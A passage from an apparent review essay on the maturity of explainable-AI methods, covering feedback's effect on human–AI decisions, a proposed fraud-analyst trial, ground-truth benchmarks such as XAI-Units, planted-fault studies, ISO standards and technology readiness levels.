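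An average near zero can hide gains in some settings and losses in others. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same experiments in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and checked whether participants found out the right answer after each case. The results below are from experiments where the AI gave explanations, and compare people using AI with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

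| Did participants get feedback? | Number of results | g | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| No | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can find out whether the AI is reliable. This makes sense, since a fraud analyst who never hears which alarms were false can't learn which of the AI's reasons precede false alarms. But only ten of the 74 papers had any conditions with feedback, and none assigned it at random, so the experiments with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways.

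Organisations could also use the model without showing people its advice first. *Beyond AI advice* compared a method that combines independent human and AI judgements with one that gives people AI advice and explanations. The combination was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse on some of the hotel-review comparisons, where people alone were barely better than chance.

### Are most studies testing the wrong thing?

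Defenders of explanations can reply that most experiments used the wrong people, tasks or explanations. Senoner and colleagues point out that earlier work often relied on laypeople or oversimplified tasks.

Differences between participants can't fully explain why explanations help in some studies and not in others. Clinicians gained little from explanations in the study by Jabbour and colleagues, and the neurosurgeons showed no measurable benefit. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with laypeople recruited online, heatmaps still raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, close to the 7.7-point gain for factory workers.

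The complaint about tasks is stronger. Berger and colleagues found that the typical study was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice and no feedback. A fraud analyst sees thousands of cases at work and eventually learns the outcomes of many of them.

The type of explanation also seems to matter, given the contrast between heatmaps and Shapley charts, and its timing may matter too. *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* found in interviews about HIV care that clinicians wanted an explanation when the prediction differed from their own judgement but saw little need for one when it matched. Most experiments, however, give participants an explanation for every case.

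A trial could test this reply directly. Professional fraud analysts would work for several weeks on past cases with known outcomes, so that experimental advice could not harm a customer. They would all know how accurate the model was on average. The trial would assign them at random to one of four groups:

- the prediction alone
- the prediction with a placebo explanation
- the prediction with a real explanation that they can check against the case
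- the prediction with that explanation and a measure of the model's uncertainty.

Half of each group would learn the outcome after each case. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* calls for much the same comparison in medicine, but without the placebo or the feedback. It also calls for researchers to record when doctors override the model and for which groups of patients the model fails.

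The trial would have to be large, because over-reliance can occur only when the model is wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in over-reliance from 50% to 40%, each group needs roughly 390 wrong predictions. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, that means about 3,900 reviews per group, compared with about 415 per condition in the Shapley audit. The trial would need even more reviews if some analysts are consistently more trusting than others.

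If real explanations helped more than both the placebo and the plain prediction, but only for analysts who got feedback, Berger and colleagues would be right that earlier studies gave people too little chance to learn. If explanations made no difference even with feedback, their defenders could no longer blame the users, the task or the lack of practice, at least for this kind of explanation in fraud detection.

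## What evidence would show that the field is mature

A trial with fraud analysts could settle whether explanations help one group do one job. Settling the wider dispute would take many such tests, and the different camps would have to agree in advance on what counts as passing, which they have not done. Orgad and colleagues write that the field "has yet to fully mature, lacking agreed-upon standards".

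The signs below would make the dispute over the field's maturity testable. The first three concern the methods' technical maturity, the next three their use in practice, and the last the effects of that use.

| Sign | Counts as met when | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with known answers | The method's error is close to zero on each kind of model behaviour it is recommended for | The test may ask a different question from the method |
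| Error bars | In repeated simulations, 95% intervals contain the true value about 95% of the time | The interval may surround the wrong quantity |
| Independent replication | A second team, using its own code, gets the same result | Both teams may rely on the same faulty package |
| Convergence | Separate teams with the same question choose the same method and settings | They may all be copying what is popular |
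| Reporting rules | Journals send back papers that omit the baseline or the method's limits | Authors may fill in a form without thinking |
| Planted faults | People who don't know about a fault find it more often with explanations than without, and raise no more false alarms | Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones |
| Better decisions | People who see explanations decide better than a randomly chosen group who see only predictions | The gain may come only from cases where the model was right |

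The list excludes downloads and citations because they measure popularity rather than maturity. Popularity also attracts more users, since nearly half of the people Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed had chosen a method partly because it was popular.

### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts tests of explanations by who takes part and how realistic the task is.

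| Level | Who takes part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts doing a real task, or part of one | Doctors diagnose patients with the help of explanations |
| Human-grounded | Usually laypeople doing a simplified task | People see an explanation and an input, and predict the model's output |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | Software measures how few features an explanation uses |

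Application-grounded tests give the strongest evidence because they measure how well the system serves its purpose, but they are slow and expensive. Human-grounded tests are cheaper and suit general questions, such as which explanations people understand best under time pressure. Functionally grounded tests are most appropriate after experiments with people have shown that the measure or type of model is a good stand-in for interpretability. They can also be appropriate when a method is too new to try on people or an experiment would be unethical.

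Doshi-Velez and Kim consider explanations written by people an important comparison in tests with experts. Testing a SHAP chart against a placebo can show whether it is better than a meaningless chart. Testing it against a note from an experienced colleague would show how much it could still improve.

"Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" proposes a table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and measured performance in the cells. Algorithms could then look for patterns in the table and suggest a method for a new task, much as a film service recommends films. Filling in the table would take many experiments, one for each cell. A completed table would be strong evidence of maturity because a hospital, for example, could look up which methods had helped with tasks like its own.

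Some systems need no explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of sorting mail by postal code, where errors matter little or long experience has shown that the system works. A fall in the use of explanations could therefore be a good sign, and a rise could mean people trust their models less.

### How a benchmark scores a method

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) test feature attribution methods on small neural networks whose weights they set by hand. They therefore know how each network works, and they derive the correct attributions by setting inputs to a baseline, usually 0.

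Suppose a network computes 2a − b, and the inputs are a = 1 and b = 3. Setting a to 0 lowers the output by 2, and setting b to 0 raises it by 3, so the correct credit is 2 for a and −3 for b. A method that returns 1.5 and −2.5 is off by 0.5 on each input, so its mean squared error is 0.25.

Each network isolates one kind of behaviour, much as a unit test in software engineering checks one function. In the "conflicting features" network, for example, some inputs cancel the effect of others. A medical model might behave this way if a normal temperature usually lowered a patient's predicted risk, but not after a drug that reduces fever. These are the errors on four of the hand-built networks:

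| Method | Weighted sum | Conflicting features | Interacting features | Logical AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| LIME (linear) | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.064 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.355 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.010 |

Every method in the table scores perfectly on a weighted sum, but none does on conflicting features. The last two rows are the most revealing to compare, because KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling both estimate Shapley values. Lee and colleagues suggest that KernelSHAP struggles because it fits a linear model to a nonlinear network. But with enough samples, that fit gives the exact Shapley values for any network. If both methods used the same baseline, most of the gap must be sampling error, which a user could reduce by running KernelSHAP with more samples.

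The benchmark also exposed a fault in Captum, a popular software library. One of the networks has inputs that cannot affect its predicted probabilities, so they should get no credit. DeepLIFT, a method that compares a network's activations with those for a baseline input, had an error of 62.9 on this test, while the other methods had none. Captum was applying one of DeepLIFT's steps at the wrong point, and correcting this reduced the error to zero. Two teams using Captum could have replicated each other's wrong results, so a good replication needs separate code.

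These tests provide certainty by using networks built by hand, but real networks are trained. Lee and colleagues also trained networks on the same data, but a trained network may not learn the intended rule. If an explanation differs from the expected answer, the method may be wrong, or the network may have learned a different rule.

### Why the right answer is hard to define

Suppose age and a disease both affect blood pressure, but the disease is unrelated to age. A good model will use age to remove irrelevant variation from the blood pressure reading, even though age by itself carries no information about the disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) calls age a suppressor variable in this case.

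Their simplest version has an outcome y and an unrelated feature x₂, and a second feature x₁ = y − x₂. The model x₁ + x₂ predicts y perfectly. If all the variables average 0, and one case has y = 1 and x₂ = 2, then x₁ = −1 and ordinary SHAP gives these credits:

| | Value | Credit | Related to the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | −1 | −1 | Yes |
| x₂ | 2 | 2 | No |

The larger credit goes to x₂, the feature unrelated to the outcome. This would count as a mistake on a benchmark whose correct answers come from the data, because x₂ should get no credit, but as correct if the answers come from the model, because the model does add x₂.

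Haufe and colleagues argue that the features an explanation marks as important should be statistically associated with the outcome, since people use explanations for purposes such as scientific discovery and finding faults in data. LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, permutation importance and counterfactuals can all fail this requirement. Linear and additive models can fail it too, so replacing a black box with a readable model does not solve the problem. Common faithfulness tests don't detect the failure, because removing a feature that has no association with the outcome can still make the predictions worse, and an explanation that highlights that feature then looks faithful.

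This requirement is right for a scientist studying the disease, but too strict for an engineer who wants to know which columns the software needs. Both could use benchmarks with known answers, but they would need different ones.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, choose the model as their standard. For tabular data, they trained a network on three features, each with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The true importance of a feature is how much the network's output changes when that feature falls by one step. They compare the true and estimated importances with

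similarity = Σ min(eⱼ, gⱼ)

where e is the explanation's share for each feature and g is the true share. If the true shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and a method gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the similarity is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8. A perfect match scores 1.

| Method | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.98 |
| LORE (derives rules from nearby cases) | 0.78 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.64 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.64 |
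| KernelSHAP | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.56 |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude from their results on tables, images and time series that current methods have significant limitations. The table above doesn't support that conclusion well. A gradient measures almost exactly the effect of a very small step, so the plain gradient was bound to score best. KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients compared each input with a baseline of 0, so they measured something else. On images, the ranking also depended on the choice of score. LIME had the lowest similarity of six methods but was the best at separating relevant regions from irrelevant ones.

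Explanations are even harder to test on ordinary photographs. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), on heat maps for image models, describes the ground truth for such photographs as "fundamentally ill-defined", because a network may recognise a bird partly from the background. Its solution is to paste simple shapes onto busy pictures that give no clue to the right class. For time series, Baer (2026) reports in *xaitimesynth* that researchers currently rebuild this kind of test from scratch for each study, and offers a shared package. Shared tests would make replication easier, provided that everyone states which question they are asking.

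### Can people find a fault they don't expect?

A benchmark without people can't show whether a practitioner would notice a fault in a model. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted faults in image models and tested both the explanations and the people reading them. In one case, they added a hospital tag to every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty, so that a model could learn to rely on the tag instead of the bones. Other models learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background.

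They then checked that each fault had affected the model. They added the tag to images that the model had not assigned to the affected class and counted how many moved into that class. They called a model faulty if more than 85% moved and normal if fewer than 10% did for any of the planted signals. This check matters because a model that ignored the tag would make every explanation method look bad.

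When the researchers knew what to look for, feature attribution could reveal a planted signal that was a visible tag or pattern, but it was less effective for blur. It also sometimes highlighted the planted signal in models that did not rely on it. A test of planted faults should therefore include models without the fault, because otherwise a method that reports a fault in every model would get a perfect score.

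Adebayo and colleagues asked two hundred people to judge whether a model that identified dog breeds was ready for use. They told a randomly chosen group about possible faults and told the others nothing. Participants saw either one of three kinds of explanation or only the model's predictions. None of the explanations helped people find a fault they had not been told about. Among those who had been told, only one method helped, and only for visible faults. That method measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user specifies, so it can't reveal a fault nobody has thought of.

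By this evidence, the field does not yet show this sign of maturity for image models. Only about half of the participants had ever trained a model, so professionals might do better. The study also did not test SHAP on tables, where a suspicious column at least has a name. Kaur and colleagues did test this, and most data scientists missed most of the faults, but their exercise had no group without explanations. Combining its realistic data problems with the control group used by Adebayo and colleagues would give a much better test.

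### Shared habits and formal standards

Counting the methods people use is an easy way to measure convergence, but the result is hard to interpret. The 34 people surveyed by Moshkovitz and colleagues used 16 attribution techniques between them, and 26.5% had trouble choosing a method's settings. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that some of this variety may be legitimate because people had different tasks. It would be fairer to give several teams the same model and question and see whether they reach the same answer.

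Published checklists, such as the one in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, are proposals from researchers. They would become a sign of maturity if journals enforced them and the quality of published explanations then improved. An editor could check this by comparing samples of papers published before and after enforcement began.

Formal standards have so far done more to define terms than to set tests. The main international document is TS 6254, a technical specification that ISO/IEC (2025) published in September. It defines 30 terms, sets out what developers, users, auditors and regulators might want from explanations, and describes the available methods. Its stated purpose is to describe approaches and offer guidance on where they apply. About two pages cover the evaluation of explanations, but the stated purpose does not include setting a minimum score for them.

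The definitions are also broader than many researchers would accept. An explanation can express a "rationale", which identifies what affected the system's decision, or a "justification", which gives enough reason to choose that decision without assuming anything about what affected it. A bank could therefore give a customer a justification that would fail any test of faithfulness but still count as an explanation. ISO/IEC also note that an explanation for end users can put comprehension and control ahead of faithfulness to the system's inner workings.

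Other guidance has a similar weakness. Haufe and colleagues find that both a preliminary German standard on explainability and the assessment guidelines from the World Health Organization and the International Telecommunication Union are too abstract to give rules for particular uses. They want developers to ask users what they need, turn those needs into a formal problem, and only then design and test a method. A standard built that way could set a different test for each use.

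### What each camp would accept

Showing that an interpretability method improves decisions requires a comparison group, because the method can change decisions without making them better. If a trial with fraud analysts succeeded at one bank, a second bank would need to repeat it before anyone could call the result general.

Even with good results, the four camps would weigh them differently. Their arguments suggest roughly these demands:

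| Camp | Technical maturity | Maturity in use | Maturity in effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The methods are ready | Correct answers to a stated question, with known conditions for failure | Trained users avoid the documented mistakes | Useful, but not needed for every purpose |
| Foundations are missing | A score that a trial has validated for the task | Users know how to check an explanation's quality | A trial with the intended users |
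| Use readable models | Not enough for high-stakes decisions, however good the average | People find faults at least as often as with a readable model | Better decisions than with the best readable model |
| Judge by actionability | Results that hold on large, realistic models | People outside the field act on the findings | A better result than simpler alternatives give |

The third row is the hardest to satisfy because it requires a comparison that most experiments leave out. A trial could make that comparison by giving one group a readable model and another a black box with explanations. If the black box group made clearly better decisions, Rudin's case would be weaker for that task, but if the groups did equally well, there would be little reason to accept the black box.

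### Technology readiness levels

Engineers measure maturity on a separate scale, technology readiness levels, which NASA introduced to track a technology from basic principles at level 1 to proven operation at level 9. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) adapts the scale and adds a level 0. In this version, a project must pass a review to move up a level.

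| Level | What the team does |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | Develops an idea and runs small experiments |
| 2–3 | Tests it in simulated conditions and writes sturdier code |
| 4 | Demonstrates it on real data for a possible application |
| 5 | Turns it into a specific capability and hands it over for product development |
| 6 | Builds it into an application to the standard of a product |
| 7–8 | Integrates it with existing systems and tests it under expected conditions |
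| 9 | Deploys it, monitors it and plans improvements |

At level 6, if the application needs explanations, the team must test whether those explanations describe the model's decisions faithfully, with the end users and their tasks in mind. Lavin and colleagues point out that explanations that help engineers often don't help anyone else.

A system's level is that of its least mature component. A bank may have run a credit model for years, but if nobody has tested the model's explanations on the people who use them, the system has not passed level 6. A deployed system also drops back to level 7 or lower when one of its components changes, for example when a bank switches from ordinary to conditional SHAP.

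Readiness levels can overstate the maturity of a technology that is widely used but poorly understood. Defence experts interviewed for *RAIL* (2026) called the traditional scale ineffective for AI. *RAIL* proposes another scale, which also sets minimum standards for alignment, justified confidence, governance, and the readiness of people and data. In its case studies, some commercial systems at level 9 on the traditional scale scored as low as 1 on the new one.

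### Where SHAP for tree models stands

SHAP for tree models on tabular data is among the strongest candidates for maturity, because software can calculate each feature's credit exactly. KernelSHAP's poor scores on conflicting features don't apply to it, since much of that error probably came from sampling.

In Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms, the functionally grounded evidence is good for one narrow question, how to divide the gap between a prediction and a stated average among the features. It is poor for the question that concerns Haufe and colleagues, which features are related to the outcome. The human-grounded evidence is mixed. People chose the better of two models slightly more often with SHAP charts than with placebo charts, but few could say what the score axis meant.

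The closest application-grounded evidence is the fraud review audit by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, where explanations raised confidence without measurably improving accuracy. The audit is an imperfect test of this method because one of its two models used boosted trees but the other was a logistic regression, and a further model approximated the Shapley values to save time. However, the approximations were close to the results of a slower calculation, so exact values would probably not have changed the result much.

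The readiness level depends on what the method is used for. SHAP for trees is at level 9 as a calculation that developers run on their own models, because companies already use it routinely. It is at level 5 as an aid for fraud analysts, because it works and teams can build it into a product, but it has not passed the level 6 test with analysts. A bank could move it up by running that test successfully with its own analysts, though the result would apply only to that task and that way of displaying the credits.
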